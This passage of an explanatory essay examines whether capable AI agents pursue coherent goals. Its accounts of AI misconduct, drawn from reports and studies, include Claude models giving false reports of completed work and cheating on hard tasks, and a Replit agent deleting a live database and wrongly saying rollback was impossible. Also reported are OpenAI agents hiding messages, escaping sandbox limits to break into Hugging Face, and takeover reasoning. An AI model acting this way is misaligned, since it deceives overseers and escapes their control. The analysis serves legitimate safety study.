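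Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step in the mathematical argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reviewed the theorems people usually cite and found none proving that agents who don't maximize expected utility risk pursuing dominated strategies. In the best-known theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but the theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Transitivity rules out the diner's circular preferences. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

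Exact indifference requires more than having no preference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 would prefer either pot if it held an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps cannot be maximizing expected utility, because a utility function would give the two options either unequal scores, which would mean a preference, or equal scores, which an extra dollar would make unequal.

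The standard way to exploit a gap takes two choices. Let $A$ be the egg with a dollar, $A^-$ the egg alone and $B$ the album. The agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but has no preference between $B$ and either of them. It may give up $A$ for a choice between $B$ and $A^-$, and then pick $A^-$, although it could have had $A$. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up $A$ takes $B$. If the agent knows the choices in advance, can reason backward from the last one and has transitive strict preferences, the policy protects it from exploitation without ever requiring it to act against a preference.

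In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Gustafsson objected that once $A$ is no longer available, the agent has no reason to rule out $A^-$. Thornley answered that he was predicting what advanced AI would do, which is separate from whether rationality requires it. An agent could follow the policy just because it prevents losses. Another commenter thought completeness was reasonable and asked for a plausible example of a powerful and useful system without it. Others replied that comparing every pair of options takes computation, which may be worth more than the losses that the comparisons prevent.

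Thornley seems to be right on the narrow point that no classic theorem shows that a powerful agent will be a nontrivial utility maximizer. The same contributor to the 2024 discussion agrees, but thinks some of his arguments are not quite right. The contributor also knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, which is the kind developers might build. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales suggests that working out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than finding a formal model of its decisions.

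Thornley also sees a practical use for his result. Useful agents with complete preferences will often have a preference about whether their shutdown button is pressed. He therefore proposes training agents to have preferential gaps, so that they do not try to influence whether it is pressed.

### Developers reward finishing the job

The second argument is based on how AI systems are developed. Developers want systems that complete long tasks, and they train and select them accordingly. In reply to Shah, Yudkowsky argues that whatever preferences are possible in principle, training that scores later outcomes will give an agent a lower score for running in circles. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$ in the CoastRunners reward formula, a pointless detour of 50 steps multiplies the value of the final reward by $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61.

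The boat in that game ran in circles because circling earned points, and training removes only the detours that lower the score. This hardly weakens the argument, since the boat was steadily pursuing its score.

Competition could have a similar effect after training. In a classroom stock market, pupils who only want the prices to show funny numbers will leave easy profits for others and soon run out of money, so traders who care about profit will dominate the market. Companies may likewise keep agents that finish their work and replace those that do not. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that solving a new problem requires a system to combine known solutions through a long chain of inferences. A system that lost track partway through could still know a great deal, but it could not do the novel work that AI companies most want.

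METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how quickly this ability is growing. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

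The recent figures are uncertain. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and the figure does not mean that the model can work unattended for 16 hours. Some successes may come from cheating.

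Even so, a rise from minutes to many hours is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable agents inevitably fail on long tasks. It is much weaker evidence that they have a stable goal of their own. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, and each step independently ruins it with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which equals one half when $n$ is about $0.69/\varepsilon$. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lengthens the feasible task from about 69 steps to about 693. Fewer errors, or better recovery from them, would produce this gain whatever the agent's goal.

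Each test also comes with its own goal. A model that repairs a database in one test and trains a classifier in another is working toward two goals that someone else set. To show that the model has a lasting goal of its own, researchers would need to find the same unrequested goal influencing its work in both tests.

### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for lasting preferences more directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they preferred, switching the order to allow for a bias toward the first or second option. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome $x$ has an average $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

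$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If a model's answers contain many circles like the diner's, no set of averages will predict them well.

The fit improved as models became more capable, measured by their scores on MMLU. Circular preferences became rarer, with a probability below 1 percent in the largest models. When answering open-ended questions, larger models also chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more often, and the largest did so over 60 percent of the time. This is the best direct evidence that consistency grows with capability, since nobody had deliberately trained the models to rank those 500 outcomes.

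How much the experiment shows about goals depends on whether the answers reflect anything beyond the questionnaire. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question. A forced choice also hides preferential gaps, because a model with no preference between the egg and the album still has to name one. Researchers could check for gaps by adding a dollar to one option, as in Thornley's test. A model may also rank outcomes consistently in its answers without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highest. The experiment shows increasingly orderly stated preferences. An agent with a lasting goal would need these, but a good imitator of human opinions might have them too.

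### Why a better objective might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training does not instill the goal it rewards. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the behavior scores well, without choosing or understanding the motives that produce it. If they are right, developers can't rely on rewarding the right goal, a solution Hägele and colleagues could propose even if they accepted the preceding argument that selection produces steady pursuit of some goal.

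Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "rewarded" human ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet people came to want things that used to help with that, such as sweet food and sex. Once people could invent new options, they made contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners. Humans are more capable than their ancestors, and they use that capability to satisfy their desires, even where this works against what selection favored.

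Hägele and colleagues use $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ for a model's consistent departure from what training rewards, and they expect it to shrink as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to grow once a system has options that it never had in training. If they are right, a perfect reward function would remove $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ but leave the more dangerous error in place.

The CoinRun agent gives the analogy with evolution some support, since it learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. But moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced the problem. Developers, unlike evolution, can redesign training in this way if they know which unintended goal to look for. In a video game, they could watch the agent run past the coin. They would have much more trouble with a system that understood its training well enough to collect every coin only while it was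 being checked, which is the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues described. The analogy makes a mismatch between the reward and the learned goal plausible, but it doesn't show how often training will produce one.

### Badly organized and still effective

Part of the disagreement comes from using "coherence" for two properties. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* proposes calling them relative and absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together, compared with how well the same parts could work after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the system can organize toward a goal.

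A system can lose relative coherence while gaining absolute coherence. The commenter suggests that Google was better coordinated when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now. An infant has perhaps five actions and directs most of them toward food and sleep. An adult has thousands, many of which work against each other, but can also plan a career. Similarly, a student who memorizes a theorem without connecting it to the rest of mathematics can solve more problems but has a less unified understanding.

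The people who ranked Sohl-Dickstein's 60 entities may have been judging something close to relative coherence. If so, their rankings could be right without being very reassuring. The commenter imagines a young orca civilization, which would be much safer beside nematode worms than beside humans, even if the worms are more coherent in the relative sense. Humans are dangerous to orcas because of how much they can organize, and their wasted effort does little to reduce that danger.

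The same commenter doubts that intelligent systems increasingly serve one grand goal. People take up new projects throughout their lives, and these need not contribute to the old ones. This weakens the view of AI as a perfect optimizer, but a goal the AI wasn't trained to have could still cause serious harm, since an AI with many unrelated projects might pursue a harmful one very competently. Another participant adds that resolving internal conflicts takes effort, which a capable system may prefer to put into its projects. A system with more open-ended goals would gain more from resolving those conflicts first.

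## The view that training rewards the appearance of success

An AI could do serious damage without having one large goal or even several organized projects. Developers might cause such damage just by training it on scores that slightly favor work that looks good over work that is good. The AI could learn only a loose collection of habits, but these would still lead to the same kind of error on task after task, most often where people are least able to check.

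Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try several approaches and keep whichever works. They can't use this method to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals people can measure quickly and goals they can't. A police force that relied on machine learning to reduce complaints might suppress them and hide its own failures.

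People would notice some of these problems and improve the measures. Christiano thinks this would work for a while, until the systems became too complex for people to correct by reasoning about them. People would then have to find corrections by trial and error too, using another measurable target. Millions of systems with simple targets would be enough to cause this failure, even if none of them plotted against anyone. Christiano also describes a separate danger, that training might produce systems that seek influence. These would score well because scoring well is a good way to gain influence, but he did not know how often training would produce them.

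### How a grader's mistakes become a habit

A flawed score produces a lasting tendency only if the grader makes mistakes in a consistent direction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that researchers trained to grab a ball with a claw, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so it looked like it was grasping the ball. Random rating mistakes would mostly have canceled out over many attempts, but this mistake favored the same trick every time.

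Training then reinforces whatever exploits the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has finished 60 percent of a long job. An honest report earns 0.6. A report that claims the job is complete earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader finds out, which happens with probability $p$. The false report therefore earns $1-p$ on average, and it beats the honest one whenever

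$$1-p > 0.6, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 0.4.$$

Suppose honest reports earn an average reward of 0.6. If thorough automatic tests catch 90 percent of false claims about code, those claims earn only 0.1 on average, so training favors honesty. If a grader catches only 10 percent of false claims in research reports, they earn 0.9, so training favors making them. The same training could therefore make an agent honest about code and misleading about research.

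There is some experimental support for this step. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased how often they exploited flawed specifications. However, in the training runs described in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers used a deliberately insecure checker and still could not get high rates of hacking. In one run, the gap between the insecure score and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of the gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed the weak tests. Even when a grader can be fooled, the agent evidently has to come across the trick often enough for training to reinforce it.

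The last step is for the habit to carry over to new situations. Ngo and colleagues' main assumption is that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes with reward. They give three reasons why unwanted goals might do so:

- Supervisors may share the same false beliefs across many tasks, so that convincing people earns more reward than telling them the truth.
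- A policy may become fixated on the feedback mechanism, such as the number that a supervisor records. This can happen even with a well-chosen reward, because tampering with the record raises the score whatever the reward is for.
- Some things, such as acquiring resources, help with so many tasks that training may reinforce them as goals in their own right.

Better grading would directly address only the false beliefs. It might also do less than developers hope, because a supervisor who penalizes every trick she catches still rewards the tricks she misses, along with honest work. A policy with situational awareness (the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances) could limit its cheating to places where it expected nobody to look. Ngo and colleagues supported these claims mostly with small examples and analogies, in a position paper about systems more capable than those of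 2022.

Ajeya Cotra had made a related argument earlier that year in *Without specific countermeasures*. In Redwood Research's summary of her scenario, AIs trained on human feedback learn to optimize the measured quality of their work instead of its actual quality, and eventually seize whatever determines their reward and protect it from human interference.

The tendency to look successful is a case of what Hägele and colleagues call $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$, because the system is doing what its training rewarded. A further worry is that this error is hard to measure, since a grader who believes a false report records a success.

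### What Greenblatt saw Claude do

Greenblatt's account for Redwood Research, published in April 2026, is mostly based on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He gave them very difficult or hard-to-check tasks, many of which were not typical software engineering. He often let them run unsupervised for a long time, with one agent planning the work and delegating parts of it to others. He was deliberately working near the limit of the models' abilities, and he expects people who supervise them closely on ordinary programming to see fewer problems. He did not run a controlled comparison, but he also considered other users' impressions. Some users told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

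In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The model was also supposed to let users interrupt the program at various points. It wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing, and the existing tests passed only because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

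Greenblatt gave the model a checklist to complete before it stopped, and then had it call in a second AI to review the work. When the reviewer found something missing, the model sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist. He next prevented the model from stopping until it said it had gone through the entire list, and it sometimes said so falsely. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly unfinished. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, because the trouble usually began after a model had done a lot of work.

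Cheating was most common on very hard tasks that had no clean automatic score. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Models were more likely to cheat when the cheat resembled a legitimate part of the work. For example, someone developing a complete attack on a piece of software may simulate part of it while working on the rest. Models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a full success. Greenblatt saw more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from its predecessor, but at about the same time he had started giving the models tasks where cheating was more likely.

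Their write-ups also misled other AIs. Greenblatt once had several agents look for ways to raise a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach blatantly cheated, but the merging model did not clearly flag this, so he wasted time having it tune the combination. It immediately confirmed the cheating when he asked. Reviewers did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for, though write-ups occasionally convinced even reviewers who were looking for the exact trick used. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, since runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better.

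One reader asked in the comments at Redwood Research how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. The quick admissions suggest that the models often could recognize the problem. They are not conclusive, because a pointed question is also a hint, and Greenblatt found that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there was one. But the conversion was unfinished and the cheating had happened, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all the admissions. Greenblatt accepts that many of his examples mix bad motives with limited ability.

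Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, and he thinks much of it comes from a "kludge of motivations", an untidy mixture that happened to do well in training. For example, penalties for long answers could teach a model to stop early, and penalties for failed tests could teach it to write only narrow tests that are sure to pass. Neither habit requires a plan to deceive. A system with a single, coherent aim of looking successful would presumably not have confessed as soon as he asked. Greenblatt also doubts that the models were pursuing a coherent misaligned goal or intentionally sabotaging his work, and he compares the causes to subconscious drives and motivated reasoning.

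### Whether the problem is going away

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70 percent chance that within a year this behavior would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He put the chance that it would be virtually eliminated at about 45 percent. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for the future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist in work where human experts often disagree and automatic checks are of little use.

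Greenblatt's forecasts run until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) collects reports of cheating by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an online discussion, one user describes experiences similar to Greenblatt's, while another finds GPT-5.6 Sol very good at software design, even though such work is hard to verify. The reports of cheating show that a related fault persists in models newer than those Greenblatt used, but they don't show how often newer models present unfinished work as finished on long unsupervised jobs, which would settle his forecasts.

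### Whether a system comes to want its reward

Even if training rewards the appearance of success, it doesn't follow that the trained system wants rewards. Alex Turner made this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He was writing about a common family of training methods called policy gradients, whose simplest update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

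Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment, $r$ for the reward and $b$ for a baseline such as the average reward. The update makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$ if that action earned more than the baseline. The reward determines how the network changes, but the network need not represent reward at all.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If training rewards an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza, while an agent that had acquired a taste for pizza would choose the pizza without the reward. By this standard, a coding agent that writes special cases to pass its tests isn't necessarily a reward optimizer, since it may have learned that special cases are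 a way to finish the job. Greenblatt proposes that Claude's target was apparent success, and his observations don't establish that it was reward.

People disagree about how widely the objection applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The formula allows a network to learn to predict what will earn reward and act on the prediction, if that works well across many tasks. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model increasingly favored hints about reward over direct instructions during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. It regards this as evidence of reward-seeking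 but a poor way to measure it, because a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

These findings count against the strong claim that such training never makes a system care about reward. They don't show that reward is the system's main motive, or that the system values reward for its own sake. A system could also please the grader to protect some other goal.

Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model helps to separate these possibilities. It is a way to reason about which patterns of thinking lead to actions that cause training and developers to keep those patterns. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, he describes three candidates. A fitness-seeker wants reward, deployment or something else closely tied to being selected. A schemer is deceptively aligned and performs well to gain long-term power for some other purpose. A kludge has narrower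 aims that worked in training, such as writing special cases for tests or flattering the user.

All three might game the tests while being trained to repair billing software, so developers can't tell which kind of system they have just from seeing it cheat in training. Their behavior could differ if, after release, the agent discovered that it could edit the record of test results. A kludge might keep writing special cases, because it had never learned to edit records. A fitness-seeker would be inclined to edit them if it still cared about the score and expected to get away with it. A schemer might leave the records alone and repair the software properly, so that the company would trust it with more access.

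Turner's objection has little effect on the argument about graders, because training can strengthen a misleading habit whether or not the system thinks about reward. It does weaken predictions that the system will find radically new ways to get reward. Mallen himself thinks a kludge is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently. He also warns that his model leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of an AI's motives.

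### From looking successful to taking control

The appendix to Greenblatt's post, most of which Mallen wrote, describes how apparent-success-seeking could lead to an AI takeover. Sloppy work annoys customers, so companies have a reason to train their models on real jobs. Rewards might then depend on results over weeks or months, including whether anyone discovered a hack. This could train a model to pursue the appearance of success over longer periods and to tamper with anything that might later expose its hacks. Once the model was powerful enough, taking control from people might be the most reliable way to keep appearing successful.

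The last step is the weakest, because developers can usually give such a system what it seeks very easily. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen acknowledges that this makes fitness-seekers safer than schemers. Many fitness-seekers would also care only about their own current task, so they would have little reason to help other copies, and they would probably misbehave early enough for people to notice.

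A simple comparison shows what the step requires. Let $c$ be the probability that the system gets what it wants by cooperating, and $s$ the probability that it gets it by attempting a takeover. Other things being equal, the attempt is worthwhile only if $s > c$. For a good score on one task, $c$ might be 0.99, so the takeover would have to be almost certain to work. But if the system wants an unbroken record over 100 periods, each with an independent 1 percent risk of failure, then

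$$c = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

and a much less reliable takeover could look attractive. The argument therefore depends on the system caring about the long run. Cutting corners on the current task is not evidence of that.

Mallen shares some of this skepticism. He replies that people are unpredictable and that an AI might not trust them to keep respecting its interests, especially after they had built something more powerful. He also doubts that AIs capable of taking over would still be fitness-seekers, partly because competition and reflection might have given them more ambitious motives. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an easily satisfied unintended preference is no more dangerous in itself than hunger, but becomes dangerous if developers make evading their control the best way to satisfy it.

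Another difficulty is that Greenblatt observed something closer to a kludge, which by Mallen's reasoning is unlikely to plan a takeover. Its habits would first have to develop into a more unified aim. Mallen suggests that a single copy might acquire an ambitious goal during a difficult task and pass it to others through shared memory or messages. People or other AIs might also win over fitness-seekers by promising them rewards. As a precedent for a trait spreading, he cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on Twitter. That example shows that a strange persona can spread, but not that many copies would work toward the same goal.

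Another of Mallen's routes to disaster avoids these difficulties because the system that does the bad work does not have to attempt a takeover. He calls it Potemkin work, after the fake villages with impressive fronts. AI companies hope to hand over much of their safety research to AI. It is hard to check whether a safety method will work on a far more capable system, whereas capability improvements show up in experiments and benchmark scores. AIs that try to do well only where someone might check would therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research. They could also give developers false confidence in their safety plans, which a later system with worse motives could exploit.

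Greenblatt's experience supports this route much better than it supports a takeover by the models he used, since write-ups persuaded reviewers that failed work had succeeded. He thinks the extra harm to safety research is probably modest so far, but expects it to grow as companies fix the faults that matter most to their customers. Mallen adds that if sloppy work by early AIs also slowed AI development, the extra time could benefit anyone who expects people, not AIs, to do the necessary safety research.

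## The view that these are ordinary engineering faults

Engineers often build dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail. They limit the damage each part can do, check its work and repair the faults they find. If AI agents need only the same treatment, misspecified goals may not deserve the priority that Hägele and colleagues give them. Some who hold this view think accidents do more harm than gamed objectives. Others expect developers to find and fix the gaming, because customers won't pay for fake results.

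### Why agents have accidents

Hägele and colleagues measure inconsistent error as a single quantity. An analysis posted on an online forum in March 2026 argues that it has at least three causes, which need different remedies:

- The agent loses track of something it read earlier. A user says at the start that the payroll files must stay, but thousands of tokens later this no longer affects what the agent does.
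- The agent never looks for the hazard, although one command or one question to the user would have revealed it.
- The agent has the relevant information in view but weighs it wrongly, perhaps because its training rarely covered such a conflict.

The author predicts that losing track accounts for most of the inconsistency on long tasks. This would explain why errors become less consistent as tasks get longer, since the other two causes should depend much less on length. To check, researchers could take failed attempts and repeat the important information just before the harmful action. If the agent then behaved well, it had probably lost track. They could also give the agent a way to ask for more information and see whether it asked and avoided the harm. Failures that persisted after both changes would come from wrong weighing, which the author expects to be rare. In that case, developers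 should worry most about training agents in settings such as SWE-bench, where a careless command seldom does lasting damage.

Nobody appears to have run these tests on the failures that Hägele and colleagues collected. The closest experiment is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt publicly reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected hazard. Agents based on five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1 percent without it.

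The researchers then focused on the scenarios each model failed most often, where harm occurred in 85 to 98 percent of sessions. After each command the agent ran, they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence. Harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62 percent for the other models. An unrelated note of the same length left harm at 83 to 98 percent. Where the user had set a rule, restating it left harm at 67 to 80 percent, so naming the hazard and its consequence reduced harm much more than repeating the rule did.

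To find the cause in individual sessions, Wang and colleagues went back to the first harmful step in 208 of them and had the model choose again under various changes. Some sessions had several causes. In 53, a warning at least halved the harm whether it came early or late, which suggests that the agent had never noticed the hazard. In only 6, the warning had to come right before the action, as one would expect if the agent had lost track. Repeating the user's rule helped in 32, but the agent could have either forgotten the rule or given it too little weight. In 42, the model kept causing harm even when warned right before the step, and most of these sessions involved Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 63, the task itself called for the harmful step or put pressure on the agent, a cause that the forum analysis leaves out.

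These results don't support the prediction that losing track is the main cause, but they aren't a fair test of it. The median session lasted only 3 to 12 turns, depending on the model, which leaves little time to lose track. The results do suggest that wrong weighing is more common than the forum author expected, at least in some models.

The results also show that a model can make the same accidental mistake consistently. Only 14 of the 208 sessions involved slips that the model seldom repeated. In the others, an agent facing the same choice usually made the same mistake, which Hägele and colleagues would count as bias. The sessions seem to come from scenarios that the models had already failed repeatedly, so slips are probably more common elsewhere.

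Wang and colleagues required agents to have a simulated user confirm actions, which is stricter than offering them a way to ask. The user approved only actions the task called for. None of the 135 sessions with this safeguard caused harm, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defense. Because asking was mandatory, we still don't know whether the agents would have asked unprompted.

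### A deleted database as a failure of the whole system

Specialists in systems safety look beyond the agent's decision. Their main theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control in a whole system of people, rules and machines. According to *AUDITA* (2026), investigators using the related method CAST avoid assigning blame and ask how and why an accident happened.

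Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to prevent accidents. They list the losses they want to avoid, then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. Next they identify unsafe control actions and work out how each could happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

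In July 2025, for example, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of a company called SaaStr, although the founder had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*). According to the incident report that Wang and colleagues used, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database.

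In their rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function in a demonstration program. The agent fixes it and runs the program's tests to check the fix. Those tests start by recreating a table in the shared database, which erases 1,206 live records.

In STPA terms, the live records are what could be lost, and the hazard is that a development command can change them. The user controls the agent through instructions, and the agent controls the database through commands. Running the tests is unsafe while they use the live database, even though checking a repair is good practice, the tests run as written, and the database carries out a valid command. The project's documentation mentions the shared database, but nothing forces the agent to read the documentation. The freeze is only an instruction, so it doesn't block the command.

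The remedy is to give the tests a temporary database. With that one change, all 15 control sessions kept their records, while current models wiped them in about half of the sessions without it. Nobody had to change the agent's reward or find out what it was trying to do. The rebuild shows that the reported cause is enough to produce the harm, but it can't establish what happened inside Replit because the researchers had no access to its logs.

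Kaya and colleagues describe two similar cases. An agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a database and its automatic snapshots, and one at PocketOS deleted a storage volume that also held the backups. Both companies recovered their data from copies that their hosting providers kept out of the agents' reach.

The same methods can help before an accident. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies them to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally. Working from public documents, the researchers found that monitoring could raise an alarm too late for anyone to intervene. They also found that the documents name someone who may expand a model's deployment but nobody who may cut it back. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably list different hazards and that a full assessment would need companies'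 internal data.

Public reports suggest that accidents deserve this attention. Of the 72 incidents of real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected, 62 involved no attacker, and data loss was the most common result. This doesn't show that accidents do more harm than gamed objectives, because the collection includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. A missing database is hard to overlook, but people may count a billing repair as a success when it only games its tests.

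### Why companies would remove the cheating

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations will try AI systems on minor work before trusting them with important decisions. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take this literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone gave such a system real power.

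Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the boat that circled for points. They think agents trained to maximize one score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but they support research on designs less prone to specification gaming. They also regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards.

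Proponents of this view expect market forces, with help from regulation, to be the main pressure on companies to control their AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their example is driverless cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A company whose coding agent faked its repairs might likewise lose customers to a more honest competitor.

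This works best when customers can tell that a product has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample, since it is hard to trace social harm to a particular feed and market forces have arguably not made companies careful enough. Customers are likely to notice faked repairs that leave them with wrong bills, as they would a car crash, but a research report that overstates its results is harder to detect, like the harms of social media, and the market may reward it for years.

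Developers do remove a lot of cheating. In its report on how its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, OpenAI says it has patched "a vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed. It gives no figures, and the claim doesn't cover hacks that nobody noticed. To use invented numbers, if a developer notices 60 percent of hacks and patches 95 percent of those, it fixes $0.60 \times 0.95 = 57$ percent of the total, leaving 43 percent. OpenAI adds that some hacks still slip through, especially as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable.

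### Whether faults show in time

The arguments from accidents and from market pressure both depend on a fault showing before it does serious harm. The best reply is that a trial on minor work is itself a proxy objective. An agent that deletes files during the trial will probably lose its access, but one that recognizes test inputs and returns the expected answers may pass and get more important work. An agent's own account may not reveal the problem either. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

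Independent audits and monitoring would catch some of these cases, but someone also has to act on the warning. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, a server that was supposed to supply them with software. By May 26, some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed such activity at about that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents taking a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

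The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19. It now accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the earlier signs. The fault showed in advance, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but this didn't prevent the attack.

All this happened during training and testing inside OpenAI. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but a research model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible. This complicates the argument about cautious customers. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis that harms occur when AI is deployed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI companies are lightly regulated and quickly put their latest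 models to work internally. It also argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. For example, hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool while their doctors consult ChatGPT on their own.

### Whether a patch removes the habit

The argument from patching also assumes that a repair removes the tendency to cheat, or at least that developers can close loopholes faster than agents find new ones. OpenAI's experience in July is a good reason to doubt this. On July 5 and 6, it removed a shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on July 7. The next day, agents started leaving messages in folder names instead of files, and they later got onto the internet through another flaw.

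OpenAI notes that the agents that found the new message system had trained while the old one was available. Training had also rewarded related behavior. One agent, asked to recreate a hidden piece of software, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Repairing a server does not undo what the agents learned. Further training might, but that is a separate remedy with its own evidence.

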